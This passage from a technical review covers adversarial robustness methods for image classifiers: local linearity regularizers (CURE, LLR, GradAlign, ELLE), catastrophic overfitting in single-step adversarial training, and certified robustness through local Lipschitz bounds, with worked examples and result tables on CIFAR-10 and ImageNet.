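| Adversarial training + RPAT | Steady change in logits, for all images | 58.22 | 24.88 |
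| RAAT | Perturbation of at most ε/10 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA have higher clean accuracy than adversarial training here, but they lose between 2.6 and 7.5 points of robust accuracy. Some of these methods give boundary images more weight and others give them smaller perturbations, so the results do not simply favor one side of the dispute. RAAT gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. RPAT gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy with almost no change in robust accuracy.

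The gains shrink when the baseline is stronger. ReBAT, which combines adversarial training with averaged weights and a gentler reduction of the learning rate, reaches 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different 18-layer network. Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% after adding RPAT. The later paper lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75% in what appears to be the same comparison, which would leave almost no improvement in robust accuracy. It reports 82.76% and 51.65% for RAAT built on ReBAT, gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points over ReBAT alone.

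## Making the loss linear around each input

RPAT limits how much the logits bend between an image and its adversarial version. A group of older methods limits how much the loss bends anywhere within ε of each training image. If the loss ℓ is exactly linear in that region, then

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the worst loss is ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The single-step attack FGSM finds this worst case exactly, and training needs no longer search.

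Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack finds, and a short search can miss the worst case if the loss bends sharply. A network can therefore lower its training loss without becoming robust, by developing a jagged loss surface whose gradients lead the attack to harmless points while adversarial examples remain elsewhere within ε. This failure is called gradient masking. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, designed a regularizer to prevent it during training, building on an earlier method that penalizes curvature.

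### Curvature regularization

The curvature of the loss is how quickly its gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that fine-tuning an ordinary network on adversarial examples greatly reduces this curvature around test images. Complex attacks also lose most of their advantage over simple ones. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, these were 61.0% and 56.9%.

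They also proved a bound that links curvature to the smallest successful perturbation r in the ℓ2 norm. Let g be the gradient at the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and c the rise in loss that changes the prediction. If a quadratic function describes the loss near the image and ν is positive, then

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For example, a two-class classifier with a single-pixel input might have a loss of 0.60 at x, with slope 2 and second derivative 50. The prediction changes when the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.693, so c is 0.093. If the loss were linear, the attacker would have to change the pixel by 0.093/2 ≈ 0.047, or 11.9/255. With the curvature, the formula gives 0.033, or 8.4/255. This distance is exact in one dimension, so the curvature reduces the required change by almost a third.

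Curvature regularization (CURE) adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the ordinary loss. Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is the length of the step. Penalizing every direction would take too much computation, but only a few directions have high curvature, and the gradient tends to point along them. The cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in the original CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE compares gradients a finite distance apart because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when the slope changes a great deal within ε.

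Computing CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 20 epochs of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an 18-layer residual network reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. A wide residual network reached 83.1% and 41.4%, compared with published figures of 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was less successful than PGD, so most of CURE's robustness looks genuine.

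### The local linearity measure

CURE compares gradients at two points and can miss bending elsewhere. Qin and colleagues instead look for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Their local linearity measure is

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

It leads to a bound on the change in the loss. For any allowed δ, adding and subtracting the gradient term gives

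ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket is never larger than γ in absolute value. Therefore

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

In the one-pixel example at ε = 8/255, the gradient term is at most 2 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.0627, and γ is ½ × 50 × 0.0314² ≈ 0.0246. The loss can rise by at most 0.0873, from 0.60 to about 0.687, which is just below the threshold of 0.693. Doubling ε doubles the gradient term to 0.125 but quadruples γ to 0.098, so bending accounts for a larger share of the possible rise at larger radii.

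Qin and colleagues used γ to study adversarial training itself. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured γ on the training images with a 50-step search. With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10. With four or more, it was on the order of 0.1. Robust accuracy followed the same pattern under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn:

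| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 83.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 45.9 |
| 8 | 87.2 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 46.1 |

Two-step adversarial training does not always fail, however. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) used it on a smaller network and reached 48.43% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD. They attribute the difference mainly to their learning-rate schedule and to the attack's step size and update rule.

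### The local linearity regularizer

The local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalizes both terms of the bound. The training objective for one image is

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. The weight λ controls the penalty on bending, and μ controls the penalty on steepness. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues set λ = 4 and μ = 3 and gave the ordinary loss a weight of 2. For ImageNet at 4/255 the three weights were 3, 6 and 3, which puts more emphasis on steepness.

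To find δ*, the inner search starts at a random point within ε of x and takes several gradient steps that increase the gap between the loss and its linear approximation. After each step, it moves the point back within ε of x if necessary. The gradient at x stays fixed during the search, so training can compute it once and reuse it. As with PGD, the search may stop at a local maximum, so the value it finds can be smaller than the true γ.

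The objective also differs slightly from the bound. The bound covers every allowed δ, and its gradient term can be as large as ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, but the penalty evaluates that term only at δ*. A steep direction along which the loss is linear could therefore contribute little to the penalty.

Cross-entropy makes this less likely, because the loss usually curves where the logits are steep. With two classes and a logit margin that changes linearly with slope s, the loss has a slope of magnitude s(1 − p) and a second derivative of s²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Reducing the curvature therefore also reduces the slope, unless p is close to 0. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of classes, in which the gradient term is at most √(2γ/p) plus a correction for the error of a quadratic approximation.

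In theory, then, penalizing γ alone can be enough. In the paper's experiments, removing the steepness penalty by setting μ to zero lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. The drop was much larger on ImageNet, where the penalty also had a larger weight.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Qin and colleagues tested their networks with an untargeted attack of 200 steps and 20 random restarts, then with the multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong class separately. Because LLR assumes a smooth loss, they replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function of similar shape. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent for a 40-layer wide residual network at ε = 8/255.

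| Method | Activation | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 85.58 | 52.34 | 46.89 |
| Adversarial training | Softplus | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | ReLU | 86.25 | 51.76 | 50.84 |
| TRADES | Softplus | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | Softplus | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| LLR | Softplus | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training with softplus has slightly higher robust accuracy than LLR under the untargeted attack. The multi-targeted attack lowers its accuracy by 5.5 points but LLR's by only 2.1, which leaves LLR three points ahead. This fits the idea that a weaker attack misses fewer adversarial examples when the loss is more linear. But TRADES drops by only 1.1 points, and it has no explicit linearity penalty.

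LLR beats TRADES by about two points on this network, but its 52.81% is only 0.23 points above the 52.58% that the published TRADES model, a slightly different wide residual network, scored under the same attack. LLR also saved little computation here, because its result required 15 inner steps per update, more than the ten that adversarial training commonly uses.

The evidence for LLR is stronger on ImageNet. The comparison there included a denoising model, an adversarially trained network with extra layers that filter noise from its internal features. All the networks had 152 layers, and their robust accuracies were measured under the untargeted attack on the first 1,000 test images.

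| Method | Radius | Inner steps | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| Denoising model | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| Denoising model | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8 | 7.5 |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 |

At 4/255, LLR gained 7.3 points of robust accuracy and 3.5 points of clean accuracy over adversarial training. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each robust accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the robust gain is unlikely to be due to chance. At 16/255, LLR lost 13 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness. Qin and colleagues doubt that this radius is a sensible target, because their attacks there erased visible objects and added faint new ones.

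Training at 4/255 took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, both on 128 TPUv3 cores. This fivefold speed-up is over a baseline that used 30 attack steps. On CIFAR-10, four steps worked almost as well as 16, so a shorter attack might have narrowed the gap in training time on ImageNet too.

### A conflicting measurement

Yang and colleagues included this regularizer, at nearly the same radius, in their comparison on CIFAR-10. It was the linearity penalty that kept high clean accuracy but gained little robustness. The next table compares their run with three by Qin and colleagues. The network names give the depth and then the width factor of a wide residual network. "Weaker attack" means the untargeted attack for Qin and colleagues' runs and ten-step PGD for Yang and colleagues' reimplementation.

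| Run | Network | Inner steps | Clean | Weaker attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both penalties | 40-8 | 15 | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |
| Original, γ only | 28-8 | 2 | 90.46 | 46.47 | 44.50 |
| Original, γ only | 28-8 | 1 | 93.03 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Reimplementation | 40-10 | Not listed | 91.44 | 22.05 | 14.58 |

Neither the attack nor network size explains the gap. Ten-step PGD is weaker than the original attacks, so it should have produced higher robust accuracy, and the reimplementation used the widest of the four networks.

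Qin and colleagues trained with softplus, an initial learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, and a radius that grew from zero over the first 15 epochs. Yang and colleagues wrote their own code and used a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum or weight decay. Their appendix doesn't mention softplus or list λ, μ or the number of inner steps for CIFAR-10. The choice of activation changed robust accuracy by at most three points for adversarial training and TRADES, but it may matter more for LLR, which relies on a smooth loss.

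The penalty seems to have been too weak in the reimplementation. Clean and robust accuracy both lie between those of the original one-step and two-step runs, and robust accuracy was only about 27% even on the training images. The multi-targeted attack lowered the network's robust accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with at most 2.5 for the other methods in that study, which is a sign that the loss still curved sharply. The network's estimated local Lipschitz constant was 94.68, over three times that of adversarial training. A small λ, too few inner steps or the slower optimizer could each have weakened the penalty.

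Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained an intermediate result in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. Their 18-layer residual network trained with LLR reached 75.02% clean accuracy and 42.18% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. With ten-step adversarial training, the same network reached 79.11% and 46.95%.

The three studies show that LLR can produce substantial robustness but depends heavily on its settings. LLR failed in Yang and colleagues' run, but one run does not show that it always fails. Only the original experiments support the claim that LLR outperforms adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

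### The collapse of single-step training

A linear loss is especially useful for adversarial training with FGSM, which computes just one gradient per attack. This training often works for many epochs and then abruptly fails, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network learned to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

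They measured linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the same epoch as the collapse. These measurements do not show which change came first.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

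Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how linearity can disappear in a much smaller network, which had a single convolutional layer of four filters and collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a small random change to the image switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

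Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this works mainly by shortening the average perturbation, because the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. The usual explanation had been that random starts make the training examples more diverse. Without random starts, FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with them. Random starts stopped working at ε = 10/255, where robust accuracy was zero.

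GradAlign adds a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment. The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy is measured with 50-step PGD on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean / robust, 8/255 | Clean / robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 / 0.0 | 73.8 / 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 / 45.1 | 72.2 / 0.0 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0 / 47.6 | 58.5 / 28.9 |
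| Two-step PGD | 82.2 / 48.4 | 68.7 / 9.9 |
| Two-step PGD + GradAlign | 81.2 / 47.8 | 61.4 / 29.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 / 50.0 | 60.3 / 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. The extra time comes from differentiating the gradients in the penalty (double backpropagation), which the gradient penalties in the previous section also require. At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust and needs only one more gradient per update than FGSM, so GradAlign is hard to justify there. It is more useful at 16/255, where some of the two-step runs collapsed. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary.

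### ELLE and later remedies

ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures linearity without computing gradients in the penalty. It draws two random points a and b within ε of the image and a random point c = (1 − α)a + αb on the line between them. The penalty is

(ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b))²,

which is zero if the loss is linear along that line. In the one-pixel example, placing a and b at the two ends of the allowed range and c at x gives a gap of 0.0246 before squaring, the same as γ. Random points usually lie closer together and give a smaller gap. For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along the vector from a to b, so ELLE penalizes curvature in random directions.

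A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to a maximum whenever the linearity error exceeds its past average by more than two standard deviations, and then decays until the next jump. The linearity error is a useful trigger because it rises sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the linearity methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack.

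| Method | Clean / robust, 8/255 | Clean / robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.02 / 42.18 | 42.81 / 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 / 43.60 | 52.49 / 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 / 44.66 | 44.35 / 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 / 42.78 | 59.73 / 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 / 44.32 | 59.21 / 18.03 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 79.11 / 46.95 | 59.64 / 24.77 |

ELLE and ELLE-A trained more than twice as fast as the three older linearity methods. ELLE-A nearly matched GradAlign at 8/255, and at 16/255 both kept far more clean accuracy than the older methods. All the linearity methods were still less robust than ten-step adversarial training, by at least 2.3 points at 8/255 and 6.5 points at 16/255, so preventing the collapse does not make a single-step attack as useful for training as a longer one.

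ELLE's penalty can also be added to other single-step methods. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise to the image before the attack step, but it can still collapse at large radii or in long training runs. At ε = 12/255, adding the penalty raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%.

Other remedies change the attack or penalize different symptoms. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a linearity penalty with a scaled attack step. The 2025 study of abnormal training images penalizes those images directly and reports negligible extra computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few input values and replaces the FGSM step with a step based on a different norm. Its method reaches 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the computation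 of FGSM training, while the best single-step method in its comparison reaches 50.10%. With the ordinary FGSM step, the same training recipe collapsed in one of three runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that a method is stable.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found in a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent it but is not necessary. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network learns to recognize FGSM perturbations as if they were backdoor triggers, patterns that make a network produce a particular output. If so, the drop in local linearity could be a symptom of the collapse. Linearity penalties prevent the collapse in many experiments, but that alone does not establish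 what causes it.

### Why linearity is not a certificate

A small γ does not imply a small Lipschitz constant. A linear function with slope 1,000 has a γ of zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. GradAlign allows such slopes because it depends only on the gradient's direction. With cross-entropy, steeper logits make the loss bend more, but this effect is weak for confident predictions. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 20 that falls with slope 400 as a single pixel changes. At ε = 8/255 the margin is still about 7.5, so the loss and γ both stay below 0.001 throughout the allowed range, even though the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at least 400.

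The bound on the loss could in principle provide a certificate. If

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x) < log 2,

the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere within ε, and the prediction cannot change. This requires a sound bound on γ, whereas the inner search can only underestimate it. If the loss in the one-pixel example were 0.61 instead of 0.60, the left side would be 0.697, above the threshold of 0.693. A search that stopped early and found a γ of 0.015 would give 0.688 and wrongly certify the image. ELLE's random points have the same problem, since they can easily miss the direction in which the loss bends most.

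## Certificates from local Lipschitz bounds

The penalties in the previous two sections make a network flatter, or its loss more linear, around the training images. They do not certify robustness at a test image, because the network can still be steep there. A gradient search around that image usually underestimates the Lipschitz constant, so the radius calculated from that estimate is too large.

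A sound bound never underestimates the local Lipschitz constant, but it can be too loose to certify anything. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. It kept 71% accuracy against PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Their sound local bound for the network was about 18,500, so certifying an image at that radius would require a logit margin of about 3,700. They could not certify any test image, although the network may well be robust on most of them.

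### What an estimated constant supports

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, use both true and estimated Lipschitz constants. They average the class probabilities of an accurate but fragile network and a robust one, giving the robust network weight a and the fragile one 1 − a.

Under attack, the fragile network can be completely wrong, which lowers the correct class's lead over a rival by at most 1 − a. The mixture therefore keeps its prediction if the robust network's own lead stays at or above (1 − a)/a. For a = 0.8, this is 0.25. Let p_i be the robust network's probability for class i, L_i the Lipschitz constant of that probability, and y the predicted class. The prediction cannot change within a radius of

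min over i ≠ y of [p_y − p_i − (1 − a)/a] / (L_y + L_i).

With true constants or sound bounds, this is a certificate. Local constants are enough if they hold throughout the ball in question.

For an ordinary robust network, Bai and colleagues estimated the constant instead. They used 20-step PGD on a wide residual network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 to search for the largest change in each class's probability within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The estimate, averaged over classes and test images, was 3.986, which corresponds to a change of about 0.125 in each probability. They infer that the certified radius is not small. For example, with a = 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, using 3.986 for both constants in the formula gives a radius of about 11/255.

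This radius is not a certificate, because PGD may have missed larger changes and an average over images does not bound the change for any one of them. Averaging over the ten classes also hides how much the outputs for the correct class and its rivals change. If the average is 0.125, the ten changes add up to 1.25. The correct class's output could fall by 0.5 and one rival's could rise by 0.5, turning a lead of 0.6 into a deficit of 0.4, while the other eight changes add up to only 0.25.

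The estimate helps explain why the mixture resists attacks in practice, since the changes that PGD finds are usually small compared with the robust network's lead. An estimate for a single image and pair of classes can also rule out a certificate. The true constants are at least as large as the estimated ones, so if the estimate gives a radius below ε, this formula cannot certify the image at ε. A quick search can therefore make a long calculation unnecessary.

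### Deleting neurons that stay constant

Huang and colleagues compute a sound local bound quickly enough to use during training. They first bound the value of every neuron when the image changes by at most ε. For a layer with weights W and biases b, if the input intervals have midpoints m and half-widths r, the output intervals before the activation have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this layer by layer produces a box of possible neuron values.

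The box can be very loose in deep networks because it lets every neuron take its worst value at once. Box-constrained propagation (BCP), an earlier training method, therefore also tracks a ball. The ball's radius at each layer is ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer. A neuron in the next layer can move by at most this radius times the norm of its own row of weights. BCP keeps the tighter of the box and ball limits for each neuron, and so do Huang and colleagues.

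A ReLU neuron whose input cannot rise above zero anywhere in the ε-ball outputs zero throughout it, so it passes no change on. The next step deletes that neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. For a network with three weight matrices, the bound becomes

L(x) ≤ ‖W₃D₂‖ · ‖D₂W₂D₁‖ · ‖D₁W₁‖,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that can vary and a 0 for every constant one. Deleting a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the global product of norms.

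For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ has two hidden units, ReLU(3x₁ − 5) and ReLU(x₂). Its score, the difference between two logits, is the sum of the hidden units minus 0.25. At the input (0.5, 1), the hidden units output 0 and 1, so the score is 0.75. The first layer has spectral norm 3 and the second √2, so the global Lipschitz bound is 3√2 ≈ 4.24 and the certified radius is 0.75/4.24 ≈ 0.18.

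If the input moves by at most ε = 0.5, then x₁ is at most 1, so 3x₁ − 5 is at most −2 and the first hidden unit stays at zero. With that unit deleted, both weight matrices have norm 1, so the local bound is 1. Dividing the score by this bound gives 0.75, but the bound holds only within 0.5 of the original input, so the certificate is 0.5.

Enlarging the ball to radius 0.75 improves the certificate here. The first hidden unit stays off until x₁ reaches 5/3, so the local bound is still 1 and the certificate is 0.75, the true distance to the decision boundary. Once the radius exceeds 1.17, the first unit can switch on, and the certificate falls back to 0.18. The exact global constant, √10 ≈ 3.16, would certify only 0.24, so most of the gain in this example comes from using a local bound rather than from tightening the product of norms.

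Huang and colleagues fix the radius ε in advance and check whether the logit margin exceeds √2·L(x)·ε. This gives a yes-or-no answer at that radius and requires no search for the best ball.

They also considered using neurons that stay on throughout the ball. Such a neuron is linear there, so one could multiply the weight matrices on either side of it before taking a norm. But in a network with three weight matrices, separating linear neurons from varying ones produces four terms, and the bound becomes the sum of their norms. This sum can exceed the global bound, so they delete only constant neurons.

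### Training the network to tighten the bound

Applying the local bound after training improves certified accuracy only slightly, from 51.3% to 51.8% on a CIFAR-10 network already trained with BCP. Huang and colleagues therefore compute the bound during training and change the activation so that more neurons can become constant.

Their clipped ReLU stops rising at a threshold θ, which the network learns separately for each neuron. A neuron is constant if its input stays below zero or above θ. Suppose the second hidden unit in the example has a threshold of 0.4. Its input stays between 0.5 and 1.5 when ε = 0.5, so both hidden units are constant and the local bound is zero. The certificate is still 0.5, even though the score has dropped from 0.75 to 0.15. But beyond a radius of 0.6 the second unit varies again, and the smaller score can certify only 0.15. Clipping therefore lowers the best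 certificate over all balls from 0.75 to 0.6, although the decision boundary has not moved.

The same idea works for the MaxMin activation, which sorts its inputs in pairs. The clipped version uses learned thresholds to bound the larger value of each pair from above and the smaller value from below.

The training loss combines cross-entropy on the ordinary logits with cross-entropy on worst-case logits. In the simplest version, the worst-case logits are the ordinary ones with √2·L(x)·ε added to every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the weight shifts from the ordinary to the worst-case logits over the first 400 of 800 epochs. Meanwhile, ε grows from zero to 0.155, slightly above the 0.141 used for certification.

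An optional sparsity loss pushes neurons towards constant output. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, the loss is

max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l).

The first term favours neurons that are always off, and the second favours neurons that are always at their ceiling. When θ is positive, no neuron can be both, so the sparsity loss never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues gave the second term a tenth of the weight of the first. On Tiny-ImageNet, an overall weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, while a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 19.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. They set the overall weight to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

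How the norms were calculated mattered much more. Each image has its own reduced matrices, so power iteration has to run separately for every image and layer. With two rounds from a random start, the CIFAR-10 network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Ten rounds raised certified accuracy to 51.6%, and two rounds starting from the vector saved for the same image in the previous epoch raised it to 54.3%. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so with too few rounds the network can apparently learn to lower the estimate without lowering the norm.

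For certification, Huang and colleagues ran power iteration until the vector changed by no more than 0.001 per round, which took 137 rounds on average for one layer. Even then, the estimated norms can be slightly too small, so the certificates are not strictly sound.

### Separating locality from the activation

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. All networks have six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The Cayley network uses orthogonal layers.

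| Activation | Bound and loss | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| ReLU | Local bound, GloRo loss | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| ReLU | Local bound, BCP loss | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| MaxMin | Cayley | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| MaxMin | Local bound, BCP loss | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

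GloRo's best result, 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy, is higher than the local bound's 70.7% and 54.3%, but this doesn't show that locality hurts, because that GloRo network used MaxMin and the local one used ReLU. Changing the activation from ReLU to MaxMin raised certified accuracy by 9.1 points for GloRo and 6.4 points for the local method, and raised clean accuracy by more than six points for both.

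With ReLU and the same type of loss, the local bound added 2.0 points of certified accuracy to GloRo and 3.0 points to BCP, along with five to six points of clean accuracy. With MaxMin, the local method beat GloRo by 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points of certified accuracy, but the two methods also used different losses. Even the ReLU comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of locality, because the local networks used clipped activations and the version with GloRo's loss kept BCP's box limits, which GloRo does not use.

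Certifying the same trained network with both bounds gives a cleaner comparison. On the ReLU network with the BCP loss, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images and the local bound certified 54.3%. The global figure is close to the 51.3% certified for the network trained with BCP, which had five points less clean accuracy. Locality thus seems to have allowed training to produce a more accurate network, and then to have certified about three points more of the test images.

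Training also affected how much tighter the local bound was than the global one. The local bound was 15% lower on the network trained with it (6.68 versus 7.89), but only 2% lower on the BCP network (11.08 versus 11.35). The locally trained network also had more varying neurons. Huang and colleagues conclude that training switched off the neurons that contributed most to the bound and left others available to improve accuracy.

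These gains are modest. The table gives the local method's best of three runs. Its ReLU network with the BCP loss averaged 54.0% certified accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Global methods have also improved since. Losch and colleagues' four-layer network slightly exceeds the best local result here, and LipNeXt certifies about ten points more even without generated images.

### Other datasets and running cost

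The largest gain from the local bound came on MNIST. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, a seven-layer ReLU network reached 96.3% clean and 55.8% certified accuracy with the local bound and GloRo's loss, compared with 92.9% and 50.1% with GloRo. With the BCP loss, certified accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, to 48.7%. Leino and colleagues had already certified 63% with GloRo on a different network. The activation may also explain this difference, since the MNIST comparison includes no MaxMin network.

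On Tiny-ImageNet, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, the local bound reached 20.7% certified accuracy with ReLU, compared with 20.0% for BCP, and 23.4% with MaxMin, compared with 22.4% for GloRo. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. The network, the largest that Huang and colleagues trained, had eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. Losch and colleagues' global method reached 26.0% certified accuracy on this dataset with slightly higher clean accuracy.

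The local bound makes training considerably slower. One epoch on the CIFAR-10 network took 6.5 seconds with GloRo, 26.0 with BCP and 69.8 with the local bound. Training with the local bound for 800 epochs takes about 15.5 hours on one V100 graphics processor. A method based on convex relaxation, which encloses the set of possible outputs in a simpler shape, needed 1,369 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the local bound added only 16% to BCP's time per epoch.

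On the CIFAR-10 ReLU network, only 13.8% of the test images needed local bounds for certification. The global bound had already certified 51.0%, and the network misclassified the other 35.2% under PGD, so those images could not count toward certified accuracy.

### Verifying a network after training

A verifier can instead check a trained network without computing a Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, which bounds the outputs over the ε-ball with linear functions. Where a ReLU might be on or off, the verifier can split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of such ReLUs.

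The baseline in this comparison is an adapted training method that combines adversarial training with a penalty on undecided neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 62,464 neurons. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the baseline reached 57.4% clean accuracy and 52.4% accuracy against PGD, and the verifier certified 51.1%. On the same architecture, the local Lipschitz method with ReLU reached 70.1% clean accuracy, 64.2% against PGD and 53.5% certified.

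The verifier was much tighter on its network, where certified accuracy was 1.3 points below accuracy under PGD, compared with a gap of 10.7 points for the local Lipschitz bound. The local method still certified more images because its network was more accurate. Verification took about 150 GPU hours, while local certification of the whole test set took seven minutes.

Even a tight verifier can fail to certify a network that was not trained to be certifiable. On an adversarially trained network of the same size, α,β-CROWN also certified 0% of the test images. The networks from the earlier sections on local penalties may therefore be just as hard to verify, however well they withstand attacks, and many of them are also much deeper.

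### Tighter bounds for fully connected networks

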